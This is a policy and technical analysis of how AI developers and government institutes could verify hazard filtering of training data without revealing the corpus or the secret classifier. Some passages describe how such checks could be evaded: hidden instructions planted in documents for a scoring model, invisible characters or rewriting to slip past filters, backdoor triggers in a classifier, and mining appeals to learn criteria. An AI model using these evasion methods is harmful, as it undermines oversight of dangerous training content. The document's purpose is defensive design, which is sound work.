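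The developer could instead supply its own program to rate text quality. The program would run in the enclave on the deleted documents and release only an average rating for each broad subject, with some noise added. The developer would then know whether it was losing valuable biology text or spam. It would still have to trust the individual decisions, and the institute would have to read the program as closely as the rest of the code, since it could be written to leak the documents it rates.

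## Making and checking criteria the developer cannot see

An institute has to build a classifier before an enclave or a proof can protect it, and may have to build it from knowledge that the law forbids the institute to share. The developer then has to accept the classifier without being able to read it, even though the institute may be mistaken, overcautious or unfriendly.

### The nuclear classifier

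The closest precedent concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the country's nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests a month after a presidential memorandum called on agencies including the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent, to test AI systems in classified settings. In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that grew out of this work.

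The NNSA's staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency developed the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. They ran these through the classifier and sent the scores to the agency, which checked them against the labels it expected. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

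FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. Because the prompts were invented, the NNSA did not have to release classified material and Anthropic did not have to show anyone its users' conversations.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier labeled the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts as benign. These misses were 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. A set of a little over 300 would have contained about 230 harmful prompts and 85 harmless ones.

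Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. By the 3/n rule of thumb, a test with no false flags among 85 prompts shows only that the rate is probably below 3.5 percent. At a rate of 3.5 percent, a filter would delete 35 million harmless documents from the example corpus of a billion.

### From conversations to documents

Anthropic's classifier screens conversations with Claude, not training data. Users who want help with a weapon usually reveal their purpose, but a physics paper can be judged only by its content. An institute would therefore need different indicators for documents, such as whether a text gives a working procedure or only describes one in general terms.

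Real conversations were also harder to classify than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step, where a model summarizes several flagged conversations together. A web corpus contains the same news many times, and a filter that reads each document once would permanently delete some of it.

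A filter program could also have a language model reread the flagged documents as a second step. For the 1,094,900 flagged documents in the example corpus, a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 128 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $400. The second step might not help, since a similar check backfired for Chen and colleagues.

The main difference is who holds the criteria. The NNSA shared its indicators with Anthropic, which built the classifier and can read all of it. Any indicators too secret to share had to be left out, and a confidential classifier would cover those. An institute that wanted to include them would have to decide how close its training data should come to the secrets.

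| What the institute trains on | What a thief would gain from the weights | Where the classifier could run |
|---|---|---|
| Shareable indicators and invented examples | Little that developers do not already have | Anywhere |
| Public documents labeled by cleared experts | A guide to which public documents matter | An enclave, if the institute accepts the risk |
| Secret documents | Possibly traces of the documents as well | Probably only government-approved machines |

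The second option looks most useful. The documents are public, so the only secret is the experts' judgment of which ones are dangerous, though that judgment may be classified if it confirms that a published method works. With the third option, the institute would probably have to treat the finished file as secret and could not send it to a developer's data center, so the developer would have to send its corpus to the institute. The institute would need a secure computing environment like the one NNSA (2026) announced in June, which the agency set up with Amazon Web Services for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information. NNSA has not said that it will train hazard classifiers there.

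### Apple's secret list

Even a well-protected criterion can be wrong, too broad, or aimed at something other than its stated target. Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to search the photos that US iPhone users stored in its cloud for known images of child sexual abuse. *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (Canetti and Kaptchuk, 2021) describes the plan and its weaknesses.

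The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit legally permitted to store images of child sexual abuse, would compute a digest of each image with a hash that tolerates small edits. Apple would hold the list of digests. Each user's phone would compute digests of the user's photos, then run a protocol with Apple's server to check whether the number of matches exceeded a threshold. If it did, Apple could decrypt the matching photos, and an employee would review them before notifying NCMEC. Otherwise, Apple would learn only that the user had not crossed the threshold. The protocol would reveal nothing to the phone in either case.

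Apple based the protocol on private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists have in common. Bellare explains in *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System* that Apple cannot see photos outside the database, and users do not learn what the database contains. Apple also published a commitment to the database so that it could not secretly change it during the protocol.

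Few critics disputed the cryptography. Canetti and Kaptchuk, cryptographers at Boston University, objected that a commitment fixes a list without showing what is on it. Someone at Apple could add the digest of an innocent photo, and the phone could not detect the addition or the match. Apple could not check how NCMEC had chosen its images. Even NCMEC could not have audited the published commitment. Apple was supposed to fill the empty slots in its table with random values, and nobody could tell a random value from the disguised digest of another image.

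The second worry was that governments could press Apple to add other material to the list, such as images of political protest. Within days, an open letter against the plan had more than 7,500 signatures. Scheffler and Mayer's 2023 survey of moderation on encrypted services, *SoK* (a different work from the model-extraction survey with the same short title), reports that civil society groups were especially alarmed about pressure from foreign governments. Apple eventually became reluctant too and never deployed the system.

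### Public proofs about a hidden list

Canetti and Kaptchuk argued that much of the first objection had a technical answer. Apple could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that its committed list was the one NCMEC had supplied, and phones could be set to take part only if given a valid proof. Proving that the images belonged on the list would be harder, because no algorithm defines child abuse material. NCMEC could prove that a separate detector would classify every listed image as sexually explicit, which would keep out ordinary photos but not lawful pornography. Alternatively, each police force, court or company that handled an image could sign a record, and NCMEC could prove that every image had the required signatures.

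*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols for three public checks that keep the list secret. A service could prove that outside groups had approved the list, prove that a particular lawful image was not on it, and eventually notify users whose photos had matched by mistake. Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical and compatible with existing designs, but say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software.

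Neither proposal prevents a government from openly demanding a wider list. Canetti and Kaptchuk concede that no proof can stop this, and they disagreed about whether Apple should deploy even an improved system.

A classifier is harder to check than a list because its criterion is spread over hundreds of millions of weights, whereas outsiders can approve a list's entries one by one. Apple's critics worried about what might be hidden in the empty slots of a table, and a neural network has far more room for hidden content.

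### Grant scoring with a hidden rubric

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) is closer to the hazard filter, because it concerns a model that scores documents. The paper considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score applications for research grants. If applicants knew the rubric, they could write for the model instead of proposing good research. But if the agency reveals nothing, they cannot tell whether it applied the rubric it had adopted.

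In this design, the agency signs a manifest containing hashes of the approved model, rubric, instructions and software, and puts it in a public log before judging begins. An enclave then scores each application and outputs a signed record that links the hashes of the original file and a cleaned-up version, the measurement, the time and the scores. An independent appeals board can compare the record with the manifest and with the file the applicant submitted. A human panel makes the final funding decision and records where it disagreed with the model.

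Applicants could hide instructions to the model in white text or in a file's metadata, so the program strips out anything a reader would not see and records suspicious content. A hazard-filter program should also remove invisible characters before scoring, because a developer that wanted to keep a dangerous paper could insert them into technical terms to stop a term list from recognizing those terms.

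Bicakci reports no implementation and makes only modest claims for the design. The record shows that the approved model processed the right file, but a badly trained model or a flawed rubric would produce equally valid records. Secrecy is also easier to keep in this design than with a hazard filter, because an applicant sees the scores for one application, whereas a removal run gives the developer a billion verdicts, from which it could copy the classifier.

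### Approval by several institutes

In the simplest form of outside approval, several institutes examine one classifier and sign its commitment. The filter program would run only with, say, three valid signatures. But each institute would have a copy of the classifier, and a leak from any of them would expose it.

Alternatively, each institute could supply its own classifier without showing it to the others, and the program could delete only documents that at least two of the three classifiers flagged. An institute that secretly trained its classifier to flag one publisher's articles could not get them deleted unless another institute's classifier flagged them too. This would also partly address the worry about growing lists, since one government could no longer widen the criteria on its own.

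Voting would also change the error rates. If each of the three classifiers has probability p of making a mistake on a document, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.001, this is about 0.000003. The table assumes that all three classifiers have the same recall and false-positive rate as the one in the example.

| Rule for deletion | Hazardous documents deleted, of 100,000 | Harmless documents deleted |
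|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95,000 | 999,900 |
| Any of three | 99,990 | 2,997,000 |
| At least two of three | 99,300 | 3,000 |
| All three | 85,700 | 1 |

Real classifiers would make many of the same mistakes, because borderline virology papers are hard for all of them to classify. If all three made a tenth of their mistakes on the same documents, the two-of-three rule would delete about 102,000 harmless documents instead of 3,000. That is about a tenth of the harmless documents a single classifier would delete, and the extra computing would cost about $4,000.

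Three suitable institutes may be hard to find. Allied agencies are the most likely to cooperate on secret material, but they may train on the same shared intelligence and answer to friendly governments. Agencies from rival countries would be more convincing to outsiders but much less likely to take part.

### A public log of versions

A single published commitment fixes one classifier, but an institute will revise its criteria as science advances. It could record every version in an append-only log, a hash tree where anyone can see additions and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Anyone who has kept an old root of the tree can ask for a short proof that the new tree still contains all the old entries. For a log of 1,000 versions, the proof takes about ten to twenty hashes.

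*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) uses such a tree for a secret blocklist on users' devices. Each device checks the tree at startup, and a few privileged auditors can rebuild the whole list from the original material. A developer could similarly refuse to load any classifier whose commitment was missing from the log. If the log also showed other developers using the same version, the developer could be sure that the institute had not made a special version for it after a dispute.

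The log should also show how much each version changed. Before adding a new version, the institute could run it and the previous one in an enclave on ten million public documents, and publish how many documents the two classified differently. If the institute widened its criteria from pathogens to all of microbiology, this number would rise sharply. Each count reveals at most 24 bits about the classifier.

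Someone other than the institute should keep the log. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when an agency maintains the manifest that outsiders use to check it, and suggests that a regulator, a standards body or a consortium keep it instead. A log also makes it easier to use a fresh classifier for each run, which would slow a developer trying to learn the criteria. The institute could log a dozen versions at once, and a public random number could decide which one each run uses.

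### Tests on agreed harmless documents

Scheffler and colleagues' proof that a lawful image is not on a list has a close equivalent for classifiers. The institute and the developer could agree on a large public archive of harmless text, such as school textbooks, court rulings and public health papers, and have the enclave count how many documents the classifier flags. With a million documents and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the count should be about 1,000 and would rarely differ from that by more than 60 by chance. Scoring a million documents takes less than one GPU-hour, which costs about two dollars.

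The institute should enter the classifier in the log before the test documents are chosen from the archive with a public random number. If it knew the documents beforehand, it could train the classifier to pass the test on them. Counting the mistakes separately for each subject would show the developer whether they fell mainly on text it values.

For public documents, the institute could do without the enclave, because it would have the classifier and the text that a prover needs. It could publish a zero-knowledge proof that each document scores below the threshold, and anyone could check the proof. At the speed Liang and colleagues report, proving 3,000 scores would take 68 GPU-hours and cost about $205.

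The public may have the opposite worry, that the classifier catches too little because the institute wants to favor a national champion. A similar test on known hazardous documents could address this. The institute would have to keep those documents secret, so outsiders would have to take someone else's word that they were hazardous.

### A cleared review panel

A panel of outside experts with security clearances could fill this role, as the privileged auditors do for the blocklist. The experts would first compute the files' hashes themselves to check that the classifier they were examining was the one in the log. They could then read the indicators, the training examples and the hazardous test documents, and publish a signed opinion.

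The panel could retrain the classifier from the institute's data and code and check that it gets the same file, since, like the developer, it cannot read the criteria from the weights. The institute would have to fix the random choices and the number format in advance. If the training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, each pass through the data would take about 24 minutes on one H100 for a classifier with 400 million parameters and about 198,000 training documents, the number O'Brien and colleagues used.

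If the files match, anything odd in the classifier must have come from the public starting model, the training code or the training examples, all of which people can inspect. Reading all 198,000 documents would take too long, but the panel could sample them and look for clusters unrelated to the stated hazard, such as hundreds of articles from one publisher. A sample could still miss a few planted examples.

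The choice of members will affect whether developers believe the panel. Developers could nominate some of them, provided those members report only a verdict. But the people best qualified to judge a virology classifier often work for the institute, its contractors or the developers, and each additional person who reads the criteria might leak them.

### Appeals against deletions

Mistakes will remain after all of these checks. A case before the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, shows how an error in a hidden list can be discovered. A user had posted a cartoon of Colombian police beating a person on the ground, and sixteen months later Meta removed it because it matched a picture in the company's internal bank of material that broke its rules on dangerous individuals and organizations. One questionable entry in such a bank can lead to the removal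 of every copy of a picture, including old ones.

Meta's user could see what was missing, but a developer can do so only after an ordinary removal run, not after a checking run or with a sealed corpus. The developer could then send the panel a deleted document, with the hashes that prove it was in the committed corpus. If the panel agreed that the document was harmless, it would sign an exception, and the program would let the document through in the next run. The developer would have to show the panel some of its data, but it could choose which documents.

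Individual appeals are too slow to correct a million mistakes. At five minutes each, reviewing the 999,900 harmless documents that the classifier deletes in the example would take more than 80,000 hours, or about 46 years of full-time work for one person. A developer would do better to appeal for a whole group, for example by asking the panel to read 400 random deletions from one journal. If nearly all of them were harmless, the institute could set a higher threshold for that journal or retrain the classifier.

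Appeals also leak information, because the developer learns from each rejection that cleared experts, not just an imperfect classifier, consider the document dangerous. A developer looking for the hazardous twelfth of its deletions could appeal every deletion and list the rejections. The institute would therefore have to limit the number of appeals and answer them in batches, reporting only the share of each batch that was harmless. Honest developers would then wait longer to recover useful documents, perhaps until they trained their next model.

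### What the developer still cannot establish

A developer can confirm that several institutes approved the classifier, that it matches an entry in the log, and that it rarely flags ordinary text. The developer can also be fairly sure that the classifier cannot send the corpus to the institute, because public code runs the weights and controls what leaves the enclave. A list of approved functions can restrict hidden code in a similar way.

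The developer cannot rule out a hidden trigger. An institute could train a classifier to behave normally on almost all text but flag any document that contains a particular phrase, such as the name of a research program. A million random test documents might not contain the phrase. Having a panel retrain the classifier makes a trigger harder to plant, but then the developer has to trust the panel.

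The developer also cannot always tell whether a deletion was right. One of its biologists might read a deleted paper and find nothing alarming in it, while the institute knows from classified work that the paper supplies a missing step. The institute cannot explain the deletion without revealing the secret, so the developer cannot distinguish it from a classifier error.

The developer may also doubt the institute's motives, particularly when the institute belongs to a government that is in dispute with the developer. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models. Anthropic disabled them for all customers and said that the security concern did not warrant the order. Yet the company had been helping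 US intelligence agencies test their systems. A company in that position might accept a government's expertise on nuclear weapons and still hesitate to let a secret government program delete parts of its corpus.

A cap on deletions would limit the damage from a faulty classifier without requiring the developer to read it. The two sides could have the public program stop if the classifier flags more than 0.2 percent of the corpus, nearly twice the share in the example. They would need a separate cap for each source, because deleting all 100,000 articles in one archive would add only 0.01 percentage points to the total. A corpus with an unusual amount of hazardous material could also exceed a cap, so the panel would have to check a sample of the flagged documents to find out whether the corpus or the classifier caused the excess.

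## Simpler arrangements, and what regulators could ask for

Much of the machinery described so far exists to hide the corpus from the institute and the criteria from the developer at the same time. If either side reveals its secret, even if only to a few people, the institute can get evidence about a filter with far less machinery. It could send inspectors to read part of the corpus, share its criteria with a few of the developer's staff, publish its classifier, or write code for the developer to run.

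### Inspectors who read samples on site

A few people with security clearances could visit a developer and read documents drawn at random from its corpus, but relying only on reading would be slow. In the example corpus of a billion documents, one in 10,000 would be hazardous if nobody had filtered it. An inspector who read 30,000 documents at a minute each would work for 500 hours and find about three hazardous ones.

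The inspectors would do much better if they brought the institute's classifier on their own computer. One GPU can score 10 million documents in under seven hours. At the stricter threshold suggested for checking runs, an unfiltered sample of that size would produce about 700 flags and a clean one about 100. At two minutes per flagged document, the inspectors could read all of them in 3 to 24 hours.

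An inspector who reads the flagged documents can also see whether they contain lecture notes or laboratory protocols, which a count would not show.

While the inspectors work, their computer holds both the secret data and the secret criteria. The developer's staff must not be alone with it or see which files the inspectors open, and the two sides should destroy the disk together at the end. A random sample of 10 million documents would also show quite accurately how the developer mixes its sources, so the developer should insist that the inspectors open only flagged files. Outsiders have to trust the inspectors' result.

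The United States could build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial AI models for the government. NIST (2026) announced in May that CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government may take part. These tests cover models' capabilities, not their training data.

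### Criteria shared under contract

The institute could instead give its criteria to a few of the developer's employees, who would pass background checks, sign a contract and run the filter as part of their ordinary work. The NNSA did something similar when it gave Anthropic the indicators for the nuclear classifier. This arrangement needs no enclave, and the employees can read what the filter deletes, so they can find its mistakes and argue about them.

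However, the institute gets no proof. The company being checked holds the criteria, runs the filter and reports the result. Its staff may also make an honest mistake, as Anthropic did when it believed for nearly a year that its classifiers were screening contractors' conversations.

Every new person who reads the criteria adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose the institute shares them with four people at each of five developers, and each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak in the first year is then 18 percent. Contracts also work badly across borders, because a government is unlikely to share sensitive criteria with a foreign company.

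### A public classifier that the developer proves it ran

If the institute publishes its classifier, the main obstacle to using a zero-knowledge proof disappears, because the developer has everything it needs to compute one. At the speeds Liang and colleagues report, proving the scores for a random sample of 30,000 documents would cost about $2,000. The developer could also run the classifier in an enclave. A physical attack on the chip could still produce a false certificate, but there would be no secret classifier to steal. Anyone could test the classifier, publish its errors and confirm that it does not single out one publisher.

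Publication also gives everyone a tool for finding dangerous papers, and it makes evasion easier. A developer could have a language model rewrite its 100,000 hazardous documents until each scored just below the threshold, and the certificate for the rewritten corpus would be valid. The rewriting would be cheap because the documents contain only about 100 million tokens.

A public classifier therefore suits knowledge that is already easy to find. An institute could publish one for textbook virology, which developers would use to delete documents. It could keep a second classifier confidential for the small part of the criteria that draws on classified work. If the institute used the confidential classifier only in checking runs, developers would never get a list of the documents it flagged.

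### Approved outside code on a hidden corpus

OpenMined and EleutherAI tried the remaining option in 2024 with OpenMined's PySyft software, which Google and its partners later used in the Gemini pilots. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the project. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted the corpus. An outside evaluator wrote and tested a search program on mock data, which had the same format as the real documents but none of their content. EleutherAI could read the program, request changes or approve it. After approving it, EleutherAI ran the program on the real corpus and inspected the results before releasing them.

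The evaluator wanted to know whether the corpus contained information about three biological agents that stood in for more dangerous ones: *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium; influenza; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless to most adults. The corpus had more than 200,000 documents, mostly uncurated web text. The UK AI Safety Institute had supplied a non-public dataset with many documents about the three agents.

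The program used TF-IDF, a standard search method that ranks a document higher the more often it contains the search term and gives less weight to words common throughout the collection. It flagged about 60 documents.

| Search term | Share of the corpus returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

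The search worked best for "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways. For the two viruses it missed about two documents in five, and most of what it returned was wrong. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. OpenMined points out that the search only had to determine whether the material was present, and it was good enough for that. A hazard filter must also find nearly all of the material.

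The evaluator saw only a summary of the results, not the documents in the corpus. EleutherAI saw the search terms, the program and the flagged documents. The arrangement therefore protected the developer's data but not the evaluator's criteria. This did not matter for terms like "influenza", but it would for a list of classified indicators.

The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the program on the right files. OpenMined lists this problem as future work, and writes that evaluators need a high degree of confidence that the evaluation ran as specified on the promised data. A commitment to the corpus and an enclave would provide most of that confidence. The project also showed that evaluators should measure how well their search works before they submit it, because this is hard to do on data they cannot see. The partners could calculate precision and recall only because they knew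 which documents the search should find.

### The options compared

| Arrangement | Who sees the corpus | Who sees the criteria | What an outsider can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Developer; inspectors see a sample | Institute | The inspectors' signatures | Time of scarce experts, who remember what they read |
| Criteria under contract | Developer | Institute and a few of the developer's staff | Nothing beyond the developer's word | More people who could leak the criteria |
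| Public classifier with a proof | Developer | Everyone | The whole certificate | The criteria help thieves and evaders |
| Approved outside code | Developer | Institute and the developer's reviewers | Nothing, unless the code runs in an enclave | Trust in the developer to run the code honestly |
| Confidential classifier | Developer | Institute | The certificate, if the hardware or the cryptography is sound | Code review, and deletions that are hard to contest |

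### What each side has reason to prefer

A developer will usually prefer to read everything that is used on its data, which favors contracts, public classifiers and approved outside code. It also gains from knowing the criteria in advance, because it can fix a bad result before anyone else sees it. An institute has an interest in keeping the criteria secret from the developer. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* lists preventing companies from "teaching to the test" among the uses of its software. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, in every earlier evaluation one side had to take a risk by revealing its model or its test.

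The largest developers have publicly accepted a form of inspection. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires yearly outside audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. Lawmakers amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others, including how auditors would protect proprietary information. These companies seem willing to accept outside audits if they control the conditions.

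TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit clause because auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A hazard-filter certificate partly addresses this objection, because whether the program ran on the committed corpus is a question of fact, though the choice of classifier and threshold would remain a matter of judgment. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), the head of a coalition of startups and small AI companies called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so few startups would have to pay for an audit.

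An institute whose criteria come from classified weapons research has reason to choose inspectors or a confidential classifier, while one concerned with well-known pathogens could publish its criteria. Inspectors can be hard to find, because few people have both a security clearance and enough knowledge of biology to judge a paper. An inspector can also visit only one developer at a time, whereas a classifier can serve many at once.

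### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the documentation of filters more closely than the filters themselves. Annex XI (in the online collection *AI Act Documents*) requires providers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from, how they curated it, with "cleaning, filtering" as examples, and how they detect unsuitable sources. A provider could satisfy this with an accurate written account, without proof that the filter ran.

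The public sees much less. Providers must publish a summary of their training content using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the required information as high-level. For example, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions "safety filtering" without saying what the filter removed.

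The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, and developers of the most advanced models can show that they meet their additional duties by following its safety chapter. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a suitable safety measure but does not require it. Signatories must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on a model's risks before releasing the model. A developer could attach a certificate to that report, and the AI Office would have to decide how much weight to give it.

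### Audits in US states

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to explain how they use third parties to assess risks, but do not require an audit. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers above a revenue threshold whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

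The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The developer may require auditors to read those materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These rules would suit inspectors who read samples of a corpus, but the bill has no provision for keeping an auditor's test secret from the developer.

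Auditors check whether the developer meets the law's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. If that framework promises to filter the corpus, an auditor can ask for evidence that the filter ran. This gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its framework vague, because auditors can't check a promise it never made. Breaking a promise carries a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation, which is no more than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company the audits cover.

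The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Most documents a hazard filter removes come from the public web, so a developer could argue that the filter addresses a risk outside the law. However, the law covers expert-level help with biological and other weapons, and a model that combines and explains many papers may give more help than any single paper.

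An auditor could accept a certificate as evidence, because Illinois SB 315 requires only that audits follow generally accepted standards and best practices. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. For a hazard filter, though, an audit that only compared the developer's documents with one another would add little to self-reporting.

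### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method.

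The commitments concern models and the controls around them, and do not single out training data. A hazard filter could count as one of these controls, and a certificate would be good evidence that it operated as intended. But each company can decide what its auditor examines. Illinois lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but the accord probably would not qualify, because that standard must require independent audits.

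As of October 2026, none of these rules requires a developer to filter its corpus or prove that it did. They don't prohibit a certificate, though, and an auditor could accept one under either the Illinois law or the accord.

### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

Standards could turn that leeway into an expectation. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) announces a joint research agreement on evaluating AI when the data, models or tests must stay confidential. Its reasons for confidentiality include intellectual property, data protection and national security, which cover both the developer's secret and the institute's. The partners will use PySyft and later OpenMined software, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards and best practices.

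The announcement does not mention hazard filters, and it gives AI's effect on productivity as an example of what the standards might help measure. But the agreement brings together a government body that could own confidential criteria and the organization whose software has already searched a hidden corpus and run inside enclaves. If CAISI issued a standard defining a valid certificate, Illinois auditors could cite it. The companies that signed the accord, which have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, could adopt it too.

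### What a regulator could ask for now

A regulator could begin by asking the developer to publish a commitment to the filtered corpus before training. Building the hash tree for the example corpus takes only a few processor-hours. The commitment alone does not show that a filter ran, but it stops the developer from substituting a cleaner corpus later. The regulator should also require the developer to keep the files. Storing four terabytes costs about $1,000 a year, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Data-protection law may oblige the developer to delete some documents, so it would need to log each deletion and keep the document's hash.

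The developer could also report how many documents its filter deleted and the filter's recall and false-positive rate on a shared set of test documents. These figures would be far more informative than the phrase "safety filtering". An auditor could then read samples of the deleted and remaining documents on the developer's premises, under conditions like those in the Illinois law.

A regulator with sensitive criteria could reserve the confidential classifier for a checking run on the same committed corpus. The developer would have to agree to this before training, because a later check would not be convincing without a commitment to the corpus. The regulator would also have to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. It could require the developer to filter again and retrain, which is expensive for a large model, or to restrict access to the finished model.
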